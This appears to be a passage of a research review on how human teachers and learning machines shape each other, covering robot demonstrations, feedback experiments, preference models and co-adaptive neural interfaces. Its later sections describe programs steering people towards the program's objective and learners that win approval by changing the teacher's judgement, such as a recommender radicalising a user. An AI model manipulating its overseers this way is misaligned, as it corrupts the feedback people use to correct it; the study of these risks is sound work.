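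People may also learn from the learner how to order lessons. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people taught a simulated robot arm to push a cube around an obstacle. Participants first chose ten starting positions and gave a demonstration from each. The robot then requested ten demonstrations, after which participants chose ten more starting positions. For half the participants, the robot's requests started near the goal and moved outwards, while for the other half, the robot requested demonstrations wherever it was most uncertain.

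Seven of the 13 people in the easy-to-hard group said they went on to choose positions of increasing difficulty themselves. In the other group, five of 13 said they had changed their strategy, often without understanding why the robot had requested help in those places. After the final lesson, the median success rate was 90% for robots in the easy-to-hard group and 0% for those in the other group. This difference doesn't measure teaching alone, because the two groups' demonstrations trained different learning algorithms, and the easy-to-hard algorithm had already done better with demonstrations from a single expert. Within the easy-to-hard group, the median improvement from the first lesson to the last was 15 percentage points, some of which could have come from practice. The robot's requests moved outwards by a fixed amount each time, so people were copying a preset order and not responding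 to the robot's mistakes.

Practice alone may do very little to improve how people teach robots. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first showed in simulation that a robot can learn badly from demonstrations that all succeed. Varying the path, the grip angle or the timing between demonstrations cut the trained robot's success rate by 70 percentage points on average. They then split 20 novices into two groups, each of which practised lifting a block 90 times. One group saw coloured cues that guided them towards a consistent path, grip and speed, and the other had no cues.

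| Task, taught without cues | Trained with cues | Practised without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Block, before training | 14% | 17% |
| Block, after training | 75% | 15% |
| Two objects in order, after training | 55% | 0% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 85% | 46% |

The figures are success rates for robots trained on each person's demonstrations. The lasting difference suggests that people can learn to give a robot more useful examples, at least for the one type of learner tested. But the cues came from experts and simulated tests, not from the mistakes of each participant's own robot. People in the unaided group gave no more useful demonstrations after 90 rounds of practice than before, even though every demonstration used to train a robot completed the task.

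## Experiments on what teachers see and how the agent can change their teaching

Teachers respond to what a learner appears to be doing. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch agents learn and explain what was happening. The participants could not teach the agents, so that expectations about how an agent would react to feedback would not affect their interpretations.

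### What observers infer

In the first study, nine people thought aloud while a Q-learning agent learned to cross a frozen lake. They made 264 statements, of which 127 fell into four themes: how the agent makes decisions (50), what it knows (36), what its goals are (23) and how it learns (18). One question was about what was going on in the agent's "brain", and this wording may have encouraged people to treat the agent as a mind.

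In a larger, preregistered study, 34 people watched six clips of the cleaning and medicine-pushing robots described in the first section and answered an open question on each theme after each clip. Hilpert and colleagues divided the 816 answers into about 1,100 statements.

| Theme | Most common kinds of statement | Statements that it was absent or lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Completing the task (276), doing it well or quickly (55) | 4 |
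| Knowledge | Of the surroundings (89), of the aims (86), of how to do the task (78) | 43 |
| Decisions | Based on expected outcomes (90), on experience (65), undirected (49) | 28 |
| Learning | From feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27) | 12 |

Participants' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose from clip to clip and closely matched its actual rewards. Participants also rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and increasingly so as learning went on. But the conditions made progress easier to judge. The researchers had explained the reward rules, and the cleaning robot's three clips condensed 10,000 practice runs into 94 seconds, so participants saw much larger changes at a time than a live trainer does.

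Participants judged the agent's strategy less reliably. The cleaning robot stored a value for each action in each situation and had no map of the room, yet one person thought it had divided the room into quadrants. Others thought it planned its route or explored systematically. Some statements about expected outcomes were partly right, since a Q-learner favours actions with higher expected reward, but this robot did not calculate those rewards by planning ahead. In the interviews, one observer inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit safely, although its reward did not include safety. A trainer who mistakes a lucky run for planning might stop correcting the agent too soon.

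The second study does not independently confirm the four themes, because the questionnaire asked about each of them directly. Asking what goals a robot has invites people to name some, which may explain why only four statements denied that it had any. It is also unclear whether people draw the same conclusions while teaching.

A robot's replies can also give a false impression of understanding. In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), people taught a robot to dance the Hokey Pokey. Five participants said its spoken acknowledgement after each move convinced them it understood, until it made mistakes. Four partly blamed themselves for its failures, for example because they had skipped a move. Teachers who blame themselves may change demonstrations that did not cause the failures.

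*The Effects of a Robot's Performance on Human Teachers* (Hedlund, Johnson and Gombolay, 2021) and *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) both treat the robot's performance as an influence on its teacher. The 2024 paper points out that some interfaces may lead people to give the same feedback for errors of very different severity.

### An agent that plays worse when ignored

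An agent can also influence its teacher through its actions. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested this in *How humans teach agents* with students who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment.

They first tested whether it matters that people know they are teaching. They told 27 people that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or how well their agents learned to play. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

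In the second experiment, some agents played worse when the trainer's feedback became less frequent. These agents tracked a score for recent feedback, in which each move counted five times as much as the one before. A trainer who responded to every move had a score of 1. One move without feedback cut the score to 0.2 and a second cut it to 0.04, while the next key press raised it above 0.8. The lower the score, the more likely the agent was to choose a move it rated below the best.

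Thirty people trained such a reactive agent. Another 30 trained agents whose deliberate mistakes were based on the feedback record of someone in the reactive group, so the mistakes did not depend on the trainer's own attention. A third group of 19 trained agents that always chose the move they rated best.

Knox and colleagues expected the reactive agents to receive the most feedback and learn the most. In the full analysis, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between groups, and both kinds of misbehaving agent played worse after training than those that always chose their best move (p = 0.015 and p = 0.024). The researchers switched off the deliberate mistakes before testing, so the worse play shows that these agents had learned less.

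The evidence that misbehaviour increases feedback comes from a smaller comparison of trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines. The ten trainers with reactive agents gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always chose their best move, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). Selecting successful trainers also undermines the random assignment, because people who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may have been more attentive to begin with. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether fatigue explains why feedback tapers.

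Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. Feedback on bad moves may have taught the agents to tell bad moves from worse ones, when they needed to learn to tell good moves from the best. Alternatively, frustrated trainers may have given less accurate feedback. Rescoring all the recorded moves by one fixed rule would help distinguish between these explanations.

Reinforcement learning usually divides actions into exploitation, taking the action currently rated best, and exploration, trying other actions to learn about them. Knox and colleagues argue that the agent's deliberate mistakes were neither, because they were meant to change the trainer's behaviour. The designers chose that purpose here, but training can also reward a learner for misleading its teacher.

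### Showing trainers a number to improve

A display can influence trainers without making the agent play badly. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, analysed data from 51 people who trained Tetris agents online for up to a week. Sixteen used the ordinary interface, 16 also saw a chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of the agent's "uncertainty".

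The uncertainty score was a weighted average of the distances between the current position and the three most similar positions that had already received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15 from nearest to farthest. If those distances were 10, 20 and 30, the score would be 16. Pressing either feedback key added the current position to the list at a distance of 0, which would lower the score in this example to 6. Wrong feedback therefore reduced the displayed uncertainty as much as correct feedback did.

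The table combines the agents' final performance with the percentages from an earlier report of the same study, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013).

| Display | Increase in training time | Increase in feedback | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
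| Uncertainty | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased feedback. Neither group's final performance differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for the lines-cleared display and p = 0.24 for the uncertainty display), although Li and colleagues describe one display as improving performance and the other as harming it. A large increase in feedback therefore need not produce a detectable improvement in the agent.

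Li and colleagues suggest that people try to improve whatever measure they are shown. To test this, they added random praise or punishment to some of the moves in the control group's records that had received no feedback. When they did this for 25% of the moves without feedback, the simulated agents' final performance and average uncertainty closely matched those of the uncertainty group. After the first 400 moves, however, a rate of 50% matched the uncertainty scores better. The simulation shows that random key presses could have caused the poorer performance, but not that trainers pressed keys at random. The performance gap may also be due to chance.

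### Showing teachers what the learner needs

In *Human and robot perception in large-scale learning from demonstration* (2011), people guided a robot through a maze over the internet. Those who saw only what the robot could perceive did worse at the task than those who saw a detailed video feed, but the robots they taught learned faster and performed more accurately. This is probably because people with the video relied on cues that the robot could not detect.

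In a study of 12 people, *Guide me through the unexpected* found that showing teachers a robot's prediction errors shifted their focus from the result of the task to what the robot expected.

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) identifies three common problems in teaching: incorrect demonstrations, demonstrations too similar to earlier ones, and situations the teacher never demonstrates. In two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, guidance raised teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180% over unguided teaching. This fits earlier findings that people taught better when given instructions (Cakmak and Thomaz) or coloured cues (Sun and colleagues).

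Uncertainty can be useful for guiding people towards more effective demonstrations, as Sakr, Zhang and colleagues propose in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstration?* The problem with Li and colleagues' score was that trainers could lower it without teaching the agent anything useful.

### Training people to fit a preference model

Guidance can also change how people compare two clips of behaviour. Most reward models are based on the assumption that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, known as its partial return. People may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning that its decisions are closer to the best available ones.

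Suppose a teacher compares two clips of the dog in the garden, each two steps long. In the first, the dog tramples the flowers and reaches the bowl, for a total of 0 points. In the second, it takes the first two steps of the clean path, for a total of −2, and has not yet reached the bowl. Under a partial-return model, the teacher has an 88% chance of preferring the first clip. Under a regret model, the teacher will almost certainly prefer the second, because trampling the flowers earns 6 points less than the best route. If the teacher chooses by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will wrongly infer that the two clean steps earned more reward than trampling the flowers and reaching the bowl.

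In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's judgements to fit the algorithm's assumption. Participants learned the scoring rules of a delivery game and then compared pairs of routes. Some saw each route's partial return or regret, while others learned to calculate one of these. For a third group, only the wording of the question changed. They were asked which route had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making", rather than which they preferred.

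In the table, the last column compares how often the learned reward functions led to near-optimal behaviour.

| Intervention | Target model | People, intervention/control | Shift towards the model | Reward learning compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the value | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Show the value | Regret | 43/42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train people | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
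| Train people | Regret | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, then test in a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| Train, then test in a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No clear change | Better |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9/9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significant | Better |

Showing the values is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the algorithm is supposed to learn. Training and rewording are practical, but their effects are less predictable. In a version of the game with random outcomes, neither reworded question significantly shifted judgements towards its target model. One of them, designed for a different model, significantly shifted judgements towards regret.

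Closer agreement with a model did not always improve what the algorithm learned. People trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but the resulting reward functions were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from partial-return comparisons. In the new game, training people to use regret improved reward learning, although their judgements did not clearly shift. The results of the smaller experiments are probably less certain than their p-values suggest, because the tests compare individual judgements and each person contributed up to 50.

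### Should people fit the algorithm?

The case for these interventions is that every such algorithm has to assume a model of how people form preferences, and no model fits everyone. If people know which model the algorithm assumes, they can convey their goals more accurately, and designers can choose a model that is easier to learn from. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this changes how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves.

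The main drawback is that other people and algorithms may misinterpret the answers. A teacher trained to use partial return would choose the clip of the dog trampling the flowers, even while thinking the dog had made a bad decision. An algorithm that assumes partial return would interpret this choice correctly, but if someone reused the data with one that assumes regret, it would infer that trampling the flowers was the better decision. The machine teacher who shifts a label to suit ridge regression creates the same problem.

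Following an unfamiliar rule also takes effort. In the new game, people trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to use partial return. Untrained people's judgements already fitted regret better than trained people's judgements fitted partial return. Changing the algorithm's assumption might therefore take less effort from people than training them, although the reward function is simpler to learn with partial return.

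These experiments cannot show whether the interventions change people's own goals, because the researchers gave participants the scoring rules. Outside a game, people may work out what they want while making comparisons, so repeatedly asking about immediate outcomes could change what they value as well as how they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training a system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Testing whether goals change would require participants with their own goals, and a way to measure those goals that does not rely on the comparisons they were trained to make.

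## Experiments in which person and machine adapt at the same time

In most of the experiments so far, either only one side could change or nobody could measure how much each side had changed. Control interfaces avoid both problems. They turn signals from a person's body, such as hand movements or muscle activity, into the movements of a cursor, a robot or an artificial limb. The decoder, the program that translates these signals, can adapt while the person learns to use it. Experimenters write the decoder, so they know its exact state at every moment, and sensors record the person's signals many times a second. A teacher who praises and scolds supplies far fewer data points, and nobody can directly observe the standard behind that feedback.

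Experimenters can also change the decoder on purpose and watch the user respond. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reviews studies of brain implants in which researchers rotated the mapping from neural activity to cursor movement. Users corrected for the rotation within tens to hundreds of trials, and aftereffects appeared when the researchers removed it. An aftereffect is good evidence that the user has changed, because the decoder has returned to its original mapping.

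The person in these experiments is a user who changes their own signals to get the cursor on the target now, whereas a teacher wants the learner to behave differently later. Because the experimenter usually sets the user's goal, these studies can show whether person and machine reach a stable pattern and which of them changed, but they provide little evidence on whether people's goals shift.

### Games between a person and a program

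In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people play against a program with a different goal. Each person set a number h by moving a mouse or a finger left and right, while the program set a number m that the person couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, which depended on both numbers, and each person was told to keep the bar as small as possible.

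Game theory offers several predictions of where such a pair will end up. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own number. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, picks its number with the other's response in mind. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of a number, and designs the rule so that the other side's best choice is the one the leader wants. For example, a parent might promise a child pocket money for every tidied room.

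The two costs were

c_H = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

c_M = ½m² + h² − hm

for the person and the program respectively. If m is fixed, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. If h is fixed, the program's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only when h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash point.

If the program always copies the person's number at once, then m = h and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the Stackelberg point with the person leading. The table adds the other outcomes that Chasnov and colleagues considered, with costs calculated from the two formulas.

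| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's ideal | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Program's ideal (reverse Stackelberg, program leads) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three programs, three outcomes

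Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. In the first, the program repeatedly moved its number a fraction α of the way towards the person's. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven values of α. As α rose from 0 to 1, people's typical choices shifted from the Nash point to the Stackelberg point, which cut their cost by almost half without raising the program's.

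People who treated the program's number as fixed and only took small steps to lower their cost would have settled at the Nash point at any speed. The participants must therefore have responded to the cost they experienced, which included the program's reaction. The result at α = 0, the slow end, doesn't show that two adapting parties find a Nash equilibrium together. The program held its number at −0.2, its value at the Nash point, so the person only had to find the number that gave the lowest bar.

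In the second experiment, the program measured how the person responded to it by playing two trials that differed only by a small constant added to its number, then comparing the person's typical choices. In theory, when the program copies the person, h falls by 0.2 for every 1 that m rises. The program's best rule is then m = 1.17h instead of m = h. The person adapts to this new rule, the program measures again, and in theory the rules settle at about m = 1.35h. After ten rounds, the responses had moved significantly from the Stackelberg prediction towards the prediction for these settled rules, in the person's favour, although the numbers people chose had not moved significantly.

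The program in the third experiment adjusted its rule to lower its own cost. It used a rule of the form m = kh, starting from k = 1, tried two slightly different values of k in successive trials, and moved k in whichever direction was cheaper for it. Under such a rule, the part of the person's cost that is proportional to h is

(2/15 − 22k/75) · h

which vanishes at k = 5/11. The person's cost is then lowest at h = 0, exactly where the program's cost is also lowest. After ten rounds, people's choices had moved significantly from the Stackelberg point towards 0, and the program's cost was no longer distinguishable from its minimum.

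At each stage, the participants' choices were consistent with the lowest bar that the program's rule allowed, so they hadn't become any worse at the game. Moving from the Stackelberg point to the program's ideal raised the person's cost by a fifth, from 0.080 to 0.096, though this was still a third below the cost at the Nash point. Chasnov and colleagues note that people could in principle have countered by reasoning about how the program chose its rule, but saw no sign that anyone did. Doing so would have been difficult, since participants never saw m and each experiment lasted under 15 minutes.

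Several of these conclusions rest on finding no significant difference from a prediction. With 20 people, such a test can miss a moderate gap, so the significant shifts between outcomes are firmer evidence than the apparent matches with predicted values. In the third experiment, the program's final rule did differ significantly from k = 5/11, even though its cost was close to the minimum. According to the formulas, the program's cost is already below 0.002 at k = 0.6, so it has little left to gain from further changes.

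The same methods can instead be used to benefit the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) consider a machine that should minimise a cost function only the human knows, such as the energy spent walking in an exoskeleton. The usual approach, inferring that function from behaviour, can be an ill-posed problem. They propose a learning algorithm for a repeated game as an alternative.

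### Steering a cursor with the forearm

In the games above, the program's goal conflicted with the person's. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes an experiment in which the person and the program shared a goal. Fourteen people each wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Madduri and colleagues published the framework in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

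Each trial lasted five minutes and began with a decoder made of random weights, so at first people could barely control the cursor. About every 18 seconds, the program calculated which decoder would have best fitted the last stretch of data, meaning the one with the smallest sum of tracking error and a penalty on the size of the decoder's weights. It then moved the current decoder a quarter of the way towards that one in the slow conditions, or three quarters of the way in the fast conditions. The penalty was either low or high, and there were two starting decoders, which made eight conditions in all. Each person went through every condition twice.

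Tracking improved within trials overall, and improved more with the slow decoder than with the fast one (p = 0.0001). Neither the penalty nor the starting decoder significantly affected tracking. A higher penalty made the decoder's weights smaller, as intended, and also changed how much effort users put in.

A one-dimensional version of Madduri's model explains how a penalty could change effort but not performance. Let E be how strongly the user contracts a muscle for a given error, and D how far the decoder moves the cursor for a given contraction. Control is perfect when E·D = 1. The user minimises (ED − 1)² + λ_E·E² and the decoder minimises (ED − 1)² + λ_D·D². Madduri solves the case of equal penalties. If they can differ, the pair rests where

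E·D = 1 − √(λ_E·λ_D) and D/E = √(λ_E/λ_D)

With both penalties at 0.01, E and D are each about 1 and their product is 0.99. Raising the decoder's penalty to 0.16 doubles E to 1.96 and halves D to 0.49, but their product only falls to 0.96, so the user works twice as hard for nearly the same control. Without penalties, every pair with E·D = 1 is a resting point, so how the work is divided depends on where the two sides started, as the final standard did in the sliding-standard example.

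A designer might want to shift effort to the user. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026), Burden said that a rehabilitation device could prompt movements that are hard to ask for in words.

The experiment supports the model less strongly than its results suggest, because pilot tests influenced the choice of settings. Madduri picked penalties that wouldn't affect tracking error, which partly explains why the experiment found no effect on tracking. The pilot tested three decoder speeds, and only the fastest harmed control. The main experiment confirms that harm, but it tested only two speeds, so it can't show which speed is best.

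### Did the user change, or only the estimate?

Madduri also studied how users adapted, using linear regression to estimate each user's "encoder" for every 20-second stretch. The encoder is the rule that turned what the user saw (the target's position and speed, and the cursor's errors) into activity in the 64 muscle channels. Muscle signals rebuilt from these estimates reproduced the cursor's velocity fairly well, with an R² of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. The estimated encoders changed less within a trial when the decoder was fast, and Madduri suggests that the decoder was changing too quickly for users to adapt.

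Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that these estimates describe the joint system and can't show what the user was doing. The proof constructs two users who produce the same estimates. The first follows a fixed rule, u = E\*x, where x is what the user sees and u is the muscle signal. The second follows a changing rule, u = (E\* + Δ)x, with the changes Δ chosen so that over each window

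Σ u·xᵀ = E\* · Σ x·xᵀ

Regression uses only these two sums, so it returns E\* for both users. Suppose the error is 1 cm at four successive moments. A user who responds with a strength of 3 each time and one who responds with 2, 2, 4 and 4 both get an estimate of 3, although the second user's response doubled halfway through.

Estimates from windows of data can also be misleading when two signals the user sees move together. If the cursor's position error is always half the target's speed, responding to the error with strength 2 looks the same as responding to the speed with strength 1. A user could switch between the two without any change in the data.

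In this construction, a real change goes undetected. Madduri's conclusions are more vulnerable to the opposite mistake, in which a user who hasn't changed appears to have changed. Waggoner raises this possibility too, because a changing decoder changes the errors that the user meets. Regression would recover the same rule from large or small errors if the user's rule were linear and the noise were unrelated to the errors, but people aren't perfectly linear. Suppose a user's push grows with the error up to 5 cm and then stays level. Errors of 20 cm give an estimated strength of 5/20, or 0.25, and errors of 10 cm give 0.5, so the estimate doubles as control improves even though the user follows the same rule throughout.

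This could even explain the difference between fast and slow decoders. Errors shrank more with the slow decoder, so a user whose behavior was nonlinear but fixed would have seemed to change more with it.

Other results in the thesis make it likely that users did learn something. Every trial began with a fresh decoder, and the second half of the session repeated the conditions of the first, but users' errors in the middle and at the end of a trial were lower in the second half (p < 0.05). The improvement therefore probably came from the users, though a change in how the electrodes recorded the signals could also have helped. This comparison doesn't show which rule the users learned, or why.

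Waggoner's main remedy is to add random probes, small changes to the decoder that don't depend on anything the user or the program has done. Because the probes are random, any consistent reaction to them must come from the user, and researchers can compare reactions to similar probes early and late in training. Chasnov and colleagues' second program did something similar by adding a small constant to its own number. Waggoner also suggests modelling the user's hidden state under stated constraints, or running longer experiments that don't keep resetting the decoder.

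A similar ambiguity affects robots that estimate what a person is trying to achieve. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, 20 people made wrist movements with and without a robot's help. For one representative participant, the robot's estimate of the person's priorities rose and then levelled off after about 20 seconds. The person's priorities may have been changing as the estimate rose, or they may have stayed the same while the estimate became more accurate.

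### Whether the decoder needs to adapt at all

Showing that both sides adapt doesn't show that both need to. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that in theory the decoder can do all its adapting before the user arrives. Wherever co-adaptation ends, it ends at some pair of user rule E′ and decoder D′ with an error L(E′, D′). The lowest error over all possible pairs can't be higher than that:

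min over D of [min over E of L(E, D)] ≤ L(E′, D′)

A designer who can compute the best pair of decoder and user rule could install that decoder from the start and leave the user to learn the rule.

Co-adaptation can also get stuck on the way. Suppose a user can make either a natural movement or an unfamiliar one that the sensors pick up more clearly, and there is a decoder to suit each. The errors might be:

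| | Decoder for natural movement | Decoder for unfamiliar movement |
|---|---|---|
| User makes natural movement | 4 | 7 |
| User makes unfamiliar movement | 6 | 1 |

If the pair starts in the top left, neither side can reduce the error by changing alone, so it stays at 4 when they take turns adapting in small steps. Installing the second decoder in one step raises the error to 7, but the user then has a reason to learn the unfamiliar movement, which lowers the error to 1.

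Merel and colleagues identify three main weak points in their argument: the best pair may be too hard to compute, and the designer may not know what the user is trying to achieve or is able to learn. In the example, a user who can't learn the unfamiliar movement is left at 7, worse off than with the decoder for natural movement. Evidence from brain implants suggests that limits on what users can learn matter. Dadarlat and colleagues describe decoder changes that users mastered within a day when their existing patterns of neural activity were enough, but that took several days when the task required new ones. Merel and colleagues' model includes a penalty for straying from a user's existing patterns, but they set its size only roughly. Their comparison also ignores how long learning takes and assumes that the signals don't drift.

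The researchers tested the idea with a simulator in which people moved their hands and a program turned the movements into artificial neural signals. This let the researchers choose which movements produced clear signals and which produced noisy ones. They made the natural strategy, moving both hands left or right together, a noisy one. In nearly all cases, people reached targets faster with the precomputed decoder than with one based on their natural movements. The exceptions were two participants in one of the three set-ups who favoured one hand, which already gave a clear signal, so the precomputed decoder could improve their performance only a little.

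Participants' estimated rules also correlated well with the theoretically best ones, so people can learn an unfamiliar scheme when moving a cursor in one dimension. But neither decoder adapted while people used it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-chosen fixed decoder beats a naive one, while the comparison with co-adaptation is only theoretical.

If the decoder does adapt, planning for the user's learning may help. Merel, Fox and colleagues found in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* that simulated users and decoders adapted to each other better when the decoder's updates allowed for changes in the user.

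### Matching the two speeds

In *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces*, De Santis (2021) views co-adaptation more favourably. The simulated interface turns eight body signals into the two coordinates of a cursor, so only two of the eight possible directions of movement affect the cursor. The simulation pairs this interface with a simulated user, neither of which has information about the task. The user repeats movements that have a visible effect, while the interface shifts towards the directions in which the user moves most.

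De Santis tried 20 learning rates each for the user and the interface, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and ran each of the 400 combinations 20 times. De Santis measured success by the angle between the directions the user favoured and those the interface read, with 0° a perfect match. The final angle averaged less than 1° for pairs with equal rates and 11.5° over all combinations. It averaged at least 40° when the user learned with a fixed interface. The worst pairings were a fast interface with a very slow user, and a very fast user with a slow interface.

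This doesn't contradict Merel and colleagues' argument. The fixed interface in De Santis's comparison came from a recording of random arm movements, not from a search for the best pair, and the simulated users learned imperfectly over the equivalent of 10 to 15 minutes. The angle also measures agreement rather than skill, so an interface that follows the user's habits can bring it close to zero without the user learning anything.

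The user model matched data from ten people reasonably well, with an average angular error of about 12°, but those people had used fixed interfaces. Nobody in the study co-adapted with a real interface at matched and mismatched speeds.

De Santis cites earlier reports by Hahne and colleagues and by Müller and colleagues that an interface that learns too fast soon makes the pair unstable and prevents the user from adapting. De Santis also cites theoretical work by Igual and colleagues in which the pair was more likely to reach a stable equilibrium when user and interface learned at different speeds, as in Borkar's theorem. These findings are compatible, because a large gap in speed can help a pair settle eventually but leave it far from agreement when a short session ends.

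Experiments with people support limiting the decoder's speed more clearly than they support matching it to the user's. Madduri describes a mouse-tracking experiment by Müller and colleagues in which performance was best when the decoder's speed stayed within a certain range. In Madduri's own experiment, the users' learning rate was unknown, so the fast decoder might have done badly for some reason other than a mismatch. It relied more heavily on the latest 20 seconds of muscle signals, and random fluctuations in those signals could have worsened its performance. If so, a fast decoder would do badly even with an equally fast user.

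### From users to teachers

A teacher can respond to a fast learner much as participants responded to the fast program in the first game. If the learner changes visibly after each piece of feedback, the teacher can try different responses and keep those that produce the behaviour they want. Their scores then reflect what works on this learner as well as what they think of its behaviour, like the false answers that help steer Peltola and colleagues' search system. A learner that updates only between sessions gives the teacher less chance to experiment. No study here tested this with teachers, but the possibility is a reason for anyone collecting feedback to record how quickly the learner updates.

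The third game also shows that sincere, sensible responses don't protect a person from a learner with a different objective. The bar was accurate and people kept it as low as they could, but the program still achieved its objective. Checking that a teacher's feedback is careful and consistent would not detect this kind of influence. Unlike these participants, who never saw the program's number and could not object to it, a teacher watches the learner's behaviour and can reject it, although the learner's objective may remain hidden.

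Merel and colleagues' shortcut of precomputing the best decoder is harder to apply to teaching because it requires knowing the user's goal. In teaching, the learner usually has to find out that goal.

Waggoner's probes carry over more directly. An experimenter could mix a few fixed recordings into a training session at random times and ask the teacher to score them alongside the learner's live behaviour. If the score for the same recording changes by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, the teacher's response has changed. The score alone can't show why it changed, since an advantage teacher would mark an old clip down as the learner improved. Asking the teacher to choose between two fixed recordings, such as the clean path and the long loop, avoids most of this problem because the choice needs no baseline. If the teacher's preference reverses and stays reversed over several repeats,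 the teacher's goal has probably changed.

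## Experiments on learners that alter the teacher's judgement

A learner that earns reward from approval can get more of it by doing the task better or by changing what the teacher approves. Suppose a teacher praises a dog whenever a flower bed looks untouched. The dog could learn to walk around the bed, to trample only the back of it, where the teacher can't see, or to romp so charmingly that the teacher stops minding about the flowers. The learner doesn't need to plan any of this, because the gradient step strengthens whatever behavior came before the praise.

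If a learner does damage where the teacher can't see it, the teacher's standard stays the same, and anyone who inspects all of the work will find the damage. But if the learner has changed that standard by charming the teacher, asking the teacher won't reveal a problem, because by then the teacher is content. In the control games, a program steered people because its designers had given it a conflicting goal, whereas here the learner's only goal is approval.

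### A teacher whose judgement the learner can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the person's judgement inside the model of the world. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, θ stood for the teacher's goals and never changed. Here θ covers anything in a person's state of mind that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and emotions, and the learner's actions can change it. The probability

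T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

says how likely action a is to lead from state s to s′ while moving the person from θ to θ′. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so the same step can earn different scores from the same person at different times. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the dog takes two walks, and on each it can use the clean path or romp in the flowers. The teacher starts out strict, scoring a clean walk +2 and a romp −1. A single romp permanently charms the teacher, who then scores a clean walk +1 and a romp +6.

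| Plan | Total by the strict teacher's scores | Total by the charmed teacher's scores | Total the dog actually receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clean | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Clean, romp | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Romp, clean | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Romp, romp | −2 | 12 | 5 |

The best plan is two clean walks by the teacher's earlier judgement and two romps by the later one. A dog that maximises the scores it receives will accept one scolding to charm the teacher, because doing so earns it 5 points instead of 4. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first push and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step.

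A system has more incentive to influence people when it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for problems with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. Maximising the scores received over a long enough period always leads to influence if the changed person would give a higher average score than the unchanged person ever could. In the garden example, those averages are 6 and 2. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence, because some influence raises the score immediately. For example, clickbait gets a click today, and only a system that looks further ahead takes account of the trust that clickbait loses.

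### Whose judgement should count?

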